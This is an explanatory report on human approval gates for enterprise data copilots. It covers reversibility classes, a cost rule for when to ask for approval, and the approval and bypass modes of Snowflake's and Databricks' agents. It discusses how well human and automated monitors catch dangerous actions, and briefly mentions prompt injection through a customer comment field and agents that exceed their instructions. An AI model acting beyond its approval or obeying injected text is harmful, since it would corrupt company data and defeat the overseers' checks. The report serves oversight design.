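# Human approval and oversight in enterprise data copilots

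## What a data copilot does and where people can step in

A data copilot is an AI system that responds to requests in ordinary language by writing queries, changing pipelines and building reports with a company's data. Most of that data sits in a data warehouse, a database that gathers records from the company's tills, website, accounting software and other systems so that staff can analyse them together. Pipelines fill the warehouse. Each one is a series of steps, usually run on a schedule, that copies data from a source, cleans it and writes it to tables, which other pipelines and reports then read. Without a copilot, a manager who wants a new figure has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, or wait for an analyst who can.

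In a data copilot, an agent makes the choices. It is a language model that picks an action and uses the result to pick the next one. A language model only produces text, as Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, so it cannot carry out these actions alone. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to use with it, such as a query to run or a file to send. The software around the model, called the orchestrator, then runs the call with its own credentials. The orchestrator also orders the steps, passes results between them and decides when to stop for a person. Control over single actions depends on the orchestrator's ability to hold or refuse a call before running it.

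Data work needs human oversight more than most office tasks do. According to *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose agent's error usually affects only the answer it has just given, while an error inside a data pipeline can spread unnoticed to whatever reads from it.

### The basic cycle

A copilot reads the request, finds the relevant data, plans, acts, inspects the result, and then continues or stops. *Build a data copilot*, a tutorial from the large data warehouse vendor Snowflake, gives a small example of this cycle. The user names a group of tables and asks for a health check. The agent looks up the tables and their row counts, finds the column in each that records when data arrived, and queries the latest date. It needs the column's name to write that last query, so each result has to come back to the model. In the demonstration data, two of the five tables pass.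 Of the other three, one last received data about three days before the check, one is empty, and one is missing about a third of the values in two of its columns.

The agent in that example plans as it goes, but other agents first write a plan that lists the intended steps with their inputs and outputs. Google's Data Engineering Agent, which builds pipelines for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, writes such a plan when a user asks it to clean raw data. According to Google Cloud's *Data Engineering Agent overview*, the agent samples up to 1,000,000 records from each table and profiles them by running queries to find problems such as duplicates, outliers and mismatched types. It then drafts fixes, and samples and profiles again to judge whether they worked, before presenting the plan.

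In the most common design for coding agents, which Weber describes as a reason-and-act loop, the model determines when the task is complete. A builder who does not want to rely on the model for this can set an external limit, and Snowflake's tutorial suggests capping the number of turns for unattended runs.

Data copilots vary widely in how much of the cycle they leave to a person. Luo and colleagues, building on *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), sort systems into six levels, from 0 to 5, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars. At level 1, the system suggests a query and a person runs it. At level 2, the system executes steps itself, inside a pipeline that a person designed. At level 3, it designs and runs the whole pipeline while people supervise. Luo and colleagues list Google's BigQuery and Snowflake's Cortex among the products that show part of this ability. They regard levels 4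 and 5, which operate without supervision, as still speculative. Approval gates, where the orchestrator must wait for an authorised person's decision, matter most at level 3. They matter less at level 1, where a person already runs every query.

A product's name does not reliably indicate its level of autonomy. Weber surveyed 22 systems and found that vendors mostly use "copilot" for software whose user confirms each step, and "agent" for software that plans many steps and shows the user only the outcome. But the "data copilot" in Snowflake's tutorial is a web app that runs every query without approval, a setting that Snowflake tells developers to use only in trusted, isolated environments. Weber's finding also relies on one person's reading of documents that came mostly from vendors.

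### A retailer's request

In an invented example, a manager at a retailer asks the company's copilot to merge duplicate customer records, refresh the quarterly revenue report and email it to finance. This is an ordinary request; Google Cloud advertises its own agent with a prompt to load customer orders, standardise the dates, remove duplicates and write the result to a clean table. The retailer's copilot takes seven steps, and a person can intervene at five kinds of point.

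| Stage | What happens | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The manager types the request | The request |
| 1 | The copilot finds the customer and sales tables | |
| 2 | It profiles the duplicates | |
| 3 | It drafts a rule for matching records | The plan |
| 4 | It merges 42,000 of 1,200,000 customer records | A single action |
| 5 | It rebuilds the revenue table | A single action |
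| 6 | It checks the revenue total | The result |
| 7 | It emails the report to finance | A single action |
| Later | Staff read the logs and the report | Review afterwards |

Up to the matching rule, the copilot has only read data. The merge and the rebuild change the company's tables, and nobody can reliably recall the email once it is sent. The steps also depend on one another in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the merge deletes one of two duplicate records but leaves its orders attached to the deleted customer number. A revenue query that matches orders to customers will then skip those orders, and finance will receive a total that is too low, even though every step finished without an error message. An approver who looked only at the email would have little chance of catching this silent error.

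Misunderstandings are easiest to prevent at the request stage. It may be unclear whether "duplicate" includes a couple who share an email address, or whether "revenue" includes orders that customers later returned. *Snowflake expands agentic AI platform with business context and governance tools* (Dotson, 2026) describes how two agents with accurate data can give incompatible answers to the same business question because nobody has settled the definition. Snowflake's remedy is a shared set of definitions that all agents use. The department responsible for a term approves its meaning beforehand, according to the Korean news report *"업무 맥락 이해하는 AI 에이전트"⋯스노우플레이크, 기업용 에이전트 기능 고도화* (최, 2026). The manager then doesn't have to define "revenue" again every quarter.

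When the copilot presents its plan, a person can reject the matching rule before any record changes. The plan should also show the copilot's assumptions, including how it counted duplicates. Google's agent would sample only part of the retailer's customer table. If it drew 1,000,000 of the 1,200,000 records at random, both records in a given duplicate pair would be in the sample only about 69% of the time, so a raw count from the sample would be too low.

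When a copilot asks for approval before a single action, the approver sees the actual tool call, which may differ from what the plan led them to expect. The plan might read "email the report to finance" while the call contains a mailing list that includes an outside contractor. According to *Navigate Genie Code*, users of Genie Code, Databricks' data agent, can click Allow or Skip on such a request, or choose an approval mode that sets how the agent handles later requests.

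After the copilot has checked the revenue total, someone in finance can review the result by comparing it with last quarter's figure or with the accounts before the report goes out. Google builds a similar stop into its Data Engineering Agent, which writes pipeline code but cannot execute pipelines, so a person has to review the code and then run or schedule it.

Reviewing the copilot's work afterwards is too late to stop the email, but it can still lead to a corrected report and a better matching rule for next quarter if the copilot has kept a record of what it did. Snowflake's tutorial suggests adding every SQL statement the agent runs to an audit log.

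Few companies would want a person at all five points of every job. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists three common arrangements: approval before consequential actions, review of results after the agent has acted, and escalation, where the agent runs until a warning sign makes it stop and ask. The retailer could use escalation for the merge, with the agent stopping to ask only if the rule matches more than, say, 50,000 records.

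### In the loop and on the loop

Such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", a term that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, it meant an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it meant a person who authorises a consequential act, and in machine learning, a person whose feedback trains the model. With AI agents, the user and the overseer are often the same person, as when the manager who wants the revenue report out by noon also decides whether the merge is safe.

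Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two roles more cleanly. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, and on the loop if it runs by default but they can stop or change it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A practical test is what happens when the person does nothing, for example because the retailer's finance lead is on holiday for a day. If the email waits for the finance lead's approval, the finance lead is in the loop and the report is delayed. If it goes out at noon unless the finance lead cancels it, the finance lead is on the loop and nobody checks it. An older scale of automation places these designs at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, but the example supports Baum and Laux's argument that the person's role changes in kind between them.

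Being on the loop can mean watching the work live and interrupting it, reading the logs every week and adjusting later runs, or setting limits before the work starts and revising them with experience. Baum and Laux distinguish live supervision from later review by whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. If the retailer's merges run overnight in a draft table and go live at nine, a reviewer at eight can still stop them. If they went live at midnight, the same reviewer could only repair the damage and change the next run.

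One person can have different roles within a single job. The retailer's manager might approve the email, watch the merge, and only set limits for the read-only queries. Describing a product as "human in the loop" is therefore not very informative without specifying which actions need approval. Among coding agents, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of a public collection of agent loops, mostly where an action was destructive, affected production systems or money, or reached outside parties. If a data copilot followed that pattern, the merge and the email would be the first actions to require approval.

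The definition's inventors acknowledge that it describes only a person's position, which does not guarantee that the person has the information, ability or authority to use that position. For example, a manager who clicks Allow without reading still counts as being in the loop.

### From Data-Copilot to always-on agents

The name "data copilot" goes back to Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), who described in *Data-Copilot* an agent they built at Zhejiang University to answer questions about Chinese stocks, funds and economic data. First, ten economics students supplied sample questions, a language model generated thousands more from them, and the agent wrote and tested reusable pieces of code to answer them. Then, when a user asked a question, the agent chained these pieces into a workflow, ran it autonomously and returned a chart, table or text. Because the agent queried data and drew charts,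 a mistake could give the user a wrong answer but did not change the source data. Later research systems also focused on completing tasks. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 45 of them in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* and found that over 90% had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms.

Commercial agents brought write access, and vendors have since changed when people approve an agent's actions. When Snowflake previewed its assistant in February 2026, *Cortex Code in Snowsight* (2026) described users reviewing suggested edits side by side with the old code before applying them. The product, now called CoCo, had more than 7,100 customers by June, according to Snowflake (2026). Its desktop version starts making changes as soon as it receives a task, unless the user or the agent switches to a read-only planning mode (Snowflake, *Agent mode and Plan mode*). Databricks has gone further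 by making automatic approval the default. In March 2026, the Genie Code documentation hosted by Microsoft still described the agent as using its tools with the user's approval. According to the current version, Databricks' *Genie Code*, an AI classifier approves those actions unless users choose to approve each one themselves. In June, *What's new in Genie Code at Data + AI Summit 2026* (Powell, Oshri and Hutchins, 2026) announced scheduled tasks that run while the user is away and leave results to review. In November, Databricks (2026) launched an always-on version of its wider Genie assistant, which works autonomously and sends decisions to people through a priority inbox and email. Google's pipeline agent still leaves execution to a person. Snowflake's position is less clear. On 3 November it announced agents that build and repair pipelines with less human intervention, as Dotson reported,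 but its product chief, Christian Kleinerman, told reporters the same day that people need to review and approve an agent's changes to something as important as a pipeline, according to 최.

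## Deciding which steps need approval

If the copilot stopped before every tool call, the retailer's manager would have to click Allow for each table the agent looks up, long before it reached the merge. Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows*, a training unit on coding agents, recommends placing people at decision points, such as merging code, deploying it or accessing secrets, and letting agents read and search without approval. Data warehouses have no standard list of such decision points. Rebuilding a revenue table may be routine at one company but risky at another where the table feeds the published accounts. A company can sort actions by asking whether someone can undo them, how many people or systems they affect, how sensitive the data is, and whether anyone would notice an error.

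### Four questions about each action

Most published schemes give a lot of weight to whether an action can be undone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on agents that build, defend and test software, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because a reversible error can be corrected at some cost. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides agents' actions into five classes and suggests a policy for each. R0 actions change nothing outside the agent, so the agent may take them freely. After an R1 action, the agent or its user can restore the exact previous state, so the agent may act and then notify someone. R2 actions have a known remedy at a bounded cost, and the agent should ask first or stay within a budget that a person has approved. Recovery from an R3 action needs another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work, so the agent should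 ask every time. R4 actions are irreversible, and the agent should never take them on its own.

A step qualifies as R1 only if a full record of the previous state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An undo command doesn't guarantee any of this. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests on a small database, a tool created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Dropping the table erased that row, although the database looked exactly as it had at the start. In another test, the tool saved each update permanently before returning, so a later ROLLBACK, the SQL command that cancels unfinished changes, had nothing to cancel. Undoing the retailer's merge could cause the same kind of loss as in the first test. If the merge runs at two o'clock and forty customers correct their addresses by four, restoring the earlier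 copy of the table erases their corrections.

Reasonable people also grade the same action differently. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings, with an AI proposing most of the answers, and agreed with 75 but chose a stricter class for another 67. Companies therefore have reason to test a vendor's claim that an action is reversible, using their own tables.

Reach is easier to measure in data work than in most office work, because many warehouses keep lineage, a record of where the data in each table, file or report came from. If lineage shows that thirty reports read the customer table, a bad merge can spoil all thirty. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. Reading ranks lowest, followed by analysis and drafts for a person. Messages to customers rank higher than notes in internal systems. Creating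 further agents or giving them credentials ranks highest, because it amplifies whatever the original agent can do.

An action's sensitivity is hard to judge in isolation. Profiling duplicate customer records changes no data, but it gives the agent names and email addresses, which it could include in any later message. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard for this problem. Once a session has read data, the guard treats any call that could send something out as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list.

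They applied the guard to 2,158 recorded test runs by general office and customer-service agents, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 29 of the runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. They also counted the approval requests each policy would have produced in 1,209 runs without an attack.

| Policy | Attack actions that would have needed approval | Requests in ordinary runs |
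|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Guard that tracks what the session has read | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The guard's advantage over asking before every write came entirely from treating web lookups as a possible leak. A company whose copilot can't reach the web should expect less benefit from the guard. Still, the comparison suggests that a policy based only on the severity of each action can miss a leak that takes several harmless-looking steps.

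The question about noticing errors concerns silent ones. Someone will usually discover a crashed pipeline by morning, but a revenue total that is 2% too low could stay in the quarterly figures for a year. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also considers whether something independent of the acting model can verify the result. The retailer can check its revenue total against the accounts, but it may have no independent list of which customers are the same person to check the merge against.

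Applied to the retailer's request, the four questions give these answers:

| Step | Can someone undo it? | What does it reach? | How sensitive is the data? | Would anyone notice an error? | Ask for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the tables | Nothing to undo | Nothing beyond the session | Low: table and column names | Probably, when the plan names the wrong table | No |
| 2. Profile the duplicates | Nothing to undo | Nothing beyond the session | High: names and contact details | Perhaps not, if the count looks plausible | No, if the manager may see this data |
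| 3. Draft the matching rule | Yes, by discarding the draft | Only the manager, until the merge | Low | Only if someone tries it on examples | As part of the plan |
| 4. Merge 42,000 records | Only from a saved copy, which erases later edits | Every report and system that reads customer records | High | Unlikely | Yes |
| 5. Rebuild the revenue table | Yes, by rebuilding it from sales records | Reports that read the table | Medium: company revenue | A large error, probably | No, but stop if the total moves by more than 5% |
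| 6. Check the revenue total | Nothing to undo | Whoever relies on the check | Medium | No, if a faulty check passes | No, but finance reviews the result |
| 7. Email the report | No | Everyone on the mailing list | High: unpublished results | A wrong recipient, perhaps; a wrong total, probably not | Yes |

The rebuild's classification is the most debatable in the table. If another pipeline reads the revenue table at midnight and pays sales bonuses based on it, the rebuild belongs in the same category as the merge, even though the SQL is the same.

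Some lists of criteria also include how likely the agent is to be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends more scrutiny when the agent is unsure what the user meant or is doing something for the first time in that setting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds whether an attacker can shape the inputs. For example, a retailer's customer could type instructions for the agent into a comment field, an attack called prompt injection.

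### A rule for when to ask

A small calculation can turn these answers into a yes or a no. Suppose a step has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong step that goes through costs L. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the company pays r for the reviewer's time. The reviewer catches a wrong step with probability d, which leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L. Reviewers sometimes reject good steps too. If this happens with probability f and costs B in delay and rework, it adds (1 − p) × f × B. Comparing the two totals shows that the company should ask a person when

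p × d × L > r + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the loss that the review can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the review.

In an invented example, a step has a 2% chance of error, a review costs $5, the reviewer has a 10% chance of rejecting a good step, and each such rejection costs $20. The right side is then $5 + 0.98 × 0.1 × $20, or $6.96. If the reviewer catches half of all errors, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × L, or 0.01L, so review is worth its cost when L is above $696.

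A catch rate of 50% may be far too high. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), testers of a coding agent caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The table applies the 50%, 13.6% and 5% rates to invented losses for the retailer's steps.

| Catch rate (d) | Review pays above | Rebuild, L = $400 | Email, L = $3,000 | Merge, L = $15,000 |
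|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $696 | Don't ask | Ask | Ask |
| 0.136 | $2,559 | Don't ask | Ask | Ask |
| 0.05 | $6,960 | Don't ask | Don't ask | Ask |

The merge justifies an approval request even with a poor reviewer, but the email justifies one only if the reviewer is reasonably alert. The threshold also depends on the other inputs. If the agent is using a new kind of matching rule and p is 10%, the threshold for a reviewer who catches half of all errors falls from $696 to $136. If p stays at 2% but rejecting a good step costs $500 because the quarterly report goes out late, the threshold rises to $5,400.

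The four questions mostly help to estimate L. L is lower when a step is easy to undo, and higher when it has wide reach or involves sensitive data. Whether anyone would notice an error affects both L and d. L is lower if staff find the error the next day rather than the next year, and d is close to zero if the approver cannot see the error.

A published model arrives at a similar rule from another direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers the share a of an agent's actions that go ahead without review, and gives the expected cost per action as

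T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, β is zero, and the company should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. This is the retailer's rule for a reviewer who catches every error and never rejects good work.

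When errors spread, the model implies that even actions that do little harm individually need some review. In its worked example, an agent whose harm per action is a third of the review cost should still have about a fifth of its actions reviewed. The model is conceptual, and nobody has fitted its numbers to data. Still, it shows how easy it is to underestimate the loss from the retailer's merge. That loss should include the wrong revenue table and the wrong email that follow from the merge, as well as the work of separating the customer records again.

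A weak system can look acceptable if its evaluation assumes good reviewers. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how much human review enterprise agents need to reach a target reliability. With the agents' performance unchanged, lowering the assumed success rate of reviewers from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies in the analysis sent every case to a person.

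### What the calculation leaves out

Some losses have no defensible dollar value. If the copilot sends a customer's home address to a violent former partner, any dollar figure for L would be falsely precise. A fixed rule suits such cases better, such as requiring a named person to approve any file with customer-level data before it leaves the company. If that person catches only one error in twenty, the rule gives weak protection, and the company may prefer not to give the copilot a tool for sending such files.

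The rule also treats d as fixed, although it tends to fall as requests multiply. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires with each request, and found that safety was highest when only some requests went to the reviewer. This was a simulation, not a study of people, but the result is consistent with the drop among Anthropic's testers. Suppose fifty trivial requests in one afternoon lower the retailer's catch rate from 50% to 30%. With the values above, the fifty reviews cost $348, and the merge review prevents $60 less in expected losses. Applying the rule to each request separately leaves out that $60.

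Asking for approval more often doesn't help with errors that the approver can't see. If the request for the merge shows only "merge 42,000 records", the approver can't tell that some orders will stay attached to deleted customer numbers. With d near zero, sending that request isn't worthwhile under the rule, however large the loss is. That result is correct for this request, but the retailer still needs a check that counts orders before and after the merge, or a request that shows the result of such a check.

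### Snowflake's approval modes

Commercial products offer a few approval modes instead of asking users to estimate these quantities. Each mode sets which actions can run without approval. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists three for the desktop version of its assistant, CoCo.

In Default Approvals, CoCo stops for approval before tool calls that could have side effects, including terminal commands and SQL. The user can allow the call once, allow the tool for the rest of the chat, always allow it on that machine, or reject the call. According to Snowflake's *Security best practices for CoCo CLI*, the command-line version runs SQL statements that read data without approval, but requires approval to insert, update, delete or create anything, or to switch roles.

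This sorting is simple and predictable, but it matches the four questions only loosely. Deleting ten rows from a scratch table triggers the same kind of approval request as deleting ten thousand customer records, while reading everyone's salary triggers none. Waghmare and Sufi add that a statement beginning with SELECT isn't necessarily read-only, because it can call functions that have side effects.

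A user who chooses "always allow" approves a tool's future actions as well as the current one. Snowflake's *Security* recommends that users who aren't sure allow a tool once or for the session. CoCo makes an exception for stored procedures, which are programs saved in the database and run with a CALL statement. Because the agent can't always determine what a procedure does, CoCo may ask again even after the user has chosen "always allow", and approving a procedure call covers only the exact statement on the screen.

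Repeated approval requests annoy people. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), users of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, objected less to approval itself than to being asked about steps they had already approved. Repeated requests are easier to justify for stored procedures, because the same procedure might merge a test table on Monday and the live customer table on Tuesday.

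CoCo's auto mode, which is in preview and off unless the user selects it, lets file reads, edits in the user's workspace and read-only SQL run without review. A language model reviews every other action, and CoCo prompts the user for approval only if the action looks risky or doesn't match the user's requests. If the review fails or takes too long, CoCo shows the ordinary approval request.

Bypass Approvals removes nearly all approval requests. A few tools still prompt the user, including those that run code inside a web page, read the clipboard or start subagents. These exceptions protect the user's computer more than the company's tables, and the retailer's merge would run without a request in this mode. Snowflake's command-line version has a separate setting that keeps requests for SQL writes even in bypass mode. The desktop mode applies to the whole machine, so someone who turns on bypass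 for an experiment in one chat also turns it on for a chat about production data.

Administrators can disable Bypass Approvals through a policy file, which Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* says is kept in a protected system folder that users cannot change. According to Snowflake's *Managed settings*, the desktop version then greys out the option and returns anyone who was using it to Default Approvals. Administrators can also use the file to block individual tools, but the SQL tool has a different name in each version, so a policy must list both names to block it in both.

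### Databricks' approval modes

In a Genie Code approval request, the user can choose Allow or Skip, or let the tool run without further approval for the rest of the chat or in every chat. The request also offers auto-approve, the default mode, and labels it as recommended. In this mode, an automatic reviewer makes the decisions. The other setting, "Ask first", leaves them to a person.

Whether auto-approve allows an action depends mainly on what the user asked for. According to Databricks, it lets the agent write to tables the user owns, and drop a table if the user named it. It blocks the agent from dropping a table the user never mentioned, changing permissions, or sending data to third parties. It also blocks operations more destructive than the request implied, such as a drop with CASCADE added, which also removes dependent objects. The agent receives the reason for the block and can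 try again with a narrower action.

This is a sensible test for an agent that goes beyond its instructions, but it is much less useful when the instructions are clear and the work is wrong. The retailer's manager asked for a merge, so auto-approve would probably let it through even if the matching rule were poor. The decision rule would require human approval at that step because the potential loss is large and the manager's request didn't settle which records count as duplicates.

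Databricks describes auto-approve as a productivity feature, not a security boundary, and tells users to keep it off when working with production data, sensitive workspaces or shared resources. Data copilots do much of their work on these, so many customers would have to change the default to follow the advice. The best argument for leaving auto-approve on by default is that human approval is a weak safeguard. In Anthropic's test, an automatic reviewer for a coding agent blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did.

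Other Databricks products handle approval differently. Genie One chat and Genie Agents generate only read-only queries, so fewer of their actions need approval. According to Databricks' *Use Genie Code for dashboard authoring*, Genie Code asks for approval before it creates or changes parts of a dashboard. A company that uses several of these products needs to check how each one handles approval.

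### Scheduled runs with nobody to ask

There is usually nobody to answer an approval request overnight. The run can either wait, which leaves the work unfinished, or proceed without human review. Neither Snowflake nor Databricks has found a third option, and which of the two Snowflake uses depends on where the run takes place.

On a user's own computer, a scheduled CoCo run pauses when it needs approval. Snowflake recommends Default Approvals for overnight work because a stalled run is safer than an uncontrolled one. To avoid stalls, Snowflake's *Automations* suggests running a new task once by hand and approving the tools it needs. This works best if the task does the same thing every night, because the earlier approval may not cover a different SQL statement. Users can also choose bypass mode, which removes the protection of approvals entirely.

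Snowflake also runs scheduled tasks on its own servers, a service it opened for public preview on 21 August 2026. Approval requests are off for these tasks, so any tool available to a run can operate without approval, according to Snowflake's *CoCo automations in CLI and Snowsight (Preview)*. Snowflake warns customers not to schedule destructive or irreversible actions unless they have deliberately set up the prompt, access rights, tools and data for them.

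A daytime test of a scheduled task can give misleading results, because the scheduled run uses the task creator's default role, not the role that was active during the test. The run may fail to reach a table that the test could read, or it may reach tables that the user didn't have in mind. A status of "succeeded" means only that the agent finished, so the email to finance may not have arrived.

Customers cannot turn off auto-approve for scheduled Genie Code runs, according to Databricks' *Genie Code scheduled tasks*. The same applies when Genie Code runs as one step of a larger job, and Databricks' *Genie Code task for jobs* advises care about which production data and shared resources the prompt can reach. Together with the advice to keep auto-approve off for production data, this implies that a cautious customer would not schedule the retailer's merge.

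The decision rule helps explain why overnight approval is unattractive. If a stalled run makes the report late and costs $200, the right side of the rule rises from $6.96 to $206.96. Even with a reviewer who catches half of all errors, review is then worthwhile only for losses above $20,696, so by this rule the $15,000 merge should go ahead without review. But most of the $200 comes from the timing. The copilot could profile the duplicates and draft the matching rule overnight, then present the merge for approval at eight, when the manager is at work and a review costs $5 again.

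## Having people approve the plan first

Before the retailer's copilot changes any records, it chooses a matching rule, a definition of revenue and a mailing list. A mistake in any of these affects the later steps, and a manager who sees only the merge at eight o'clock may not know which rule produced it. If the manager reviews the plan first, they can correct the mistake by editing a line of text. This works only if the plan is detailed enough for someone to find the mistake and the copilot then follows the plan.

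### From a request to a plan

The copilot first has to settle what the manager's request means. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) sorts problem requests into types, and several fit this one. "Duplicate" is vague because it doesn't specify when two records belong to the same customer. "Revenue" could match two columns, one with tax and one without, or finance and marketing may have written down conflicting definitions. If the manager had asked for "my region's revenue", the answer would depend on which region is the manager's, which the database may not record. Other requests have no valid answer. If the warehouse doesn't record returns, the copilot can't report revenue after returns, and it should explain that instead of quietly substituting a similar figure.

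Next, the copilot chooses its sources. The retailer might have customer records in the till system, the web shop and a copy that marketing made last spring, and only some of these are current. The copilot then puts the steps in order. It has to move each duplicate's orders to the customer number being kept before it deletes the duplicate, and do both before rebuilding the revenue table.

Finally, the plan needs outputs and checks. The merge allows a strict check on revenue. Combining two records for the same customer doesn't change what anyone bought, so revenue calculated from the same orders should be identical before and after, to the cent. If it falls, some orders are probably no longer linked to a customer.

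Here are two plans for the same request:

| | Vague plan | Checkable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Clean up duplicate customers | Merge records with the same email address and full name, ignoring capitals. Keep the most recently updated record. About 42,000 of 1,200,000 records match |
| Tables changed | Not stated | Orders (new customer numbers), customers (duplicates removed), quarterly revenue (rebuilt) |
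| Revenue | Refresh the revenue figures | Completed orders in the quarter, before tax, minus returns. Pending orders don't count |
| Recipients | Send the report to finance | The four people on the finance reporting list, all employees |
| Checks | Make sure everything looks right | Every order has a customer. Revenue from the same orders is identical before and after the merge. Stop if the new total differs from the current report by more than 5% |

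The manager has no grounds to reject the vague plan, since it only repeats the request. With the checkable plan, they might notice that a father and son who share a name and a family email address would become one customer. They would also learn that the plan includes changing the orders table, which was not part of the request.

### When the copilot should ask

A reasonable rule is for the copilot to ask the manager a question when two plausible readings of a request lead to different results and neither the data nor the company's approved definitions show which one is meant. If the copilot guessed instead, the manager might not notice the guess when checking the plan. But a manager who was asked about every detail would soon stop answering carefully.

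*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) turns this into a procedure and illustrates it with a revenue question. A shop has three completed orders, worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no amount recorded. SQL skips missing values when it adds up a column, so the total is $100 whether or not pending orders count. If someone fills in the missing amount as $50, the total is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them, so the user has to say which one they mean. AskWise runs the candidate queries on each possible version of the data. It asks the user about a choice only if changing that choice alone changes the answer, and it stops once every remaining combination gives the same result.

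The test of AskWise resembles the retailer's problem. Each of 120 sales tasks had one ambiguous term and three uncertain decisions about duplicate records. Over 1,920 simulated runs, a policy that never asked questions gave 580 wrong answers, or 30%. Asking all four questions every time eliminated the errors, but 79% of the questions made no difference to the answer. AskWise also made no errors, and its quickest version asked an average of 0.84 questions per run. A real copilot will do worse, because the simulated users always answered truthfully and the list of candidates always included the correct reading.

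Two readings of a question that give the same answer today may give different answers later, which matters for a report that runs every quarter. Liang and colleagues took pairs of queries for different readings of the same question and swapped two values in one column of the data. In 424 of 1,206 pairs, the queries agreed before the swap and disagreed afterwards. The retailer should therefore decide whether pending orders count, even if the choice makes no difference this quarter. For a question asked only once, the copilot can leave such a choice unresolved if it doesn't affect the answer.

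A good clarifying question shows what depends on the answer. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes a system that runs each interpretation of a request and bases its question on the differences in the results. The retailer's copilot could ask whether to match customers on email address and full name, which would merge 42,000 records, or on email address alone, which would merge 61,000. It can get both counts without changing any records, and the difference gives the manager a reason to consider couples and families who share an email address before choosing.

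Models often fail to detect when a question needs clarification. In the ABISS tests, ten models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, treated about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. They were much better at using clarification once they had it. After a simulated user gave a relevant reply, the accuracy of their SQL was on average within 3 percentage points of what they achieved when they had the information from the start.

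*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this ability. Its full version has 600 tasks, which include changing data as well as reading it, and a simulated user answers the model's questions. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 17% of the tasks when it could choose when to ask questions, and 8.67% when it had to follow a fixed conversation format.

Newer results are much higher, but on an easier set of tasks. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 tasks from the benchmark's smaller version. It answered 22.8% correctly without interaction, and 74.3% when it could explore the database and ask questions. The study included only tasks that the agent could solve once it had every clarification, so these scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's, but they do isolate the large effect of missing information. A plain accuracy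 score can also include many lucky answers. In 40% of the tasks, the agent got the right answer although it had left at least one ambiguity unresolved.

Telling the agent to ask ten questions raised its accuracy to 88.9%, but about half of the questions were unimportant or unanswerable. When told to plan its questions first, it planned an average of 4.1 per task but asked only 3.3, because after a few answers it became confident and went straight to the SQL. Li and colleagues fixed this by keeping the list of questions in software outside the model. The agent can ask, drop or add questions, but the software rejects the final SQL until the list is empty. The agent then asked about 87.5% of the known ambiguities, up from 80.8% when the plan was only text in the conversation. Accuracy rose slightly on the smaller set of tasks and fell slightly, from 69.8% to 67.1%, on a larger one. A data copilot's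 approval gate could work the same way, with the orchestrator refusing to present a plan as ready while it has open questions.

### Four ways to write a plan

A plan can be a few paragraphs of prose, a graph of steps, generated code, or a query in a restricted language between SQL and English, and each form suits a different kind of reviewer.

| Format | What a reviewer can check | What a reviewer can easily miss |
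|---|---|---|
| Prose | The goal, the definitions and the assumptions | How the copilot will turn a sentence into SQL |
| Graph of steps | The order, missing steps, and which tables feed which | The logic inside each step |
| Generated code | The exact operation | A wrong business rule in correct SQL, or anything at all if the reviewer can't read SQL |
| Restricted query language | The sources, the columns and each intermediate table | How the system interprets a condition written in ordinary words |

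The retailer's manager could probably catch the father-and-son problem in prose but not in code. A data engineer might notice only in the code that the merge deletes records before it moves their orders. Showing the plan in both formats makes sense when the request needs both kinds of knowledge.

### BigQuery's agent, from plan to Apply

Google's Data Engineering Agent uses three of these formats in turn, starting with prose. According to Google Cloud, a plan generally contains the objective, an outline of the steps, the agent's assumptions, the files it intends to modify, any cleaning or optimisation, and a phased order of work. The user revises the plan by typing feedback, for example asking for all intermediate tables to be views (saved queries that store no data of their own). Plans for moving data from one table layout to another are more exact. For these, the agent classifies every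 field as copied directly, derived, joined or aggregated, so a reviewer can check the mapping field by field.

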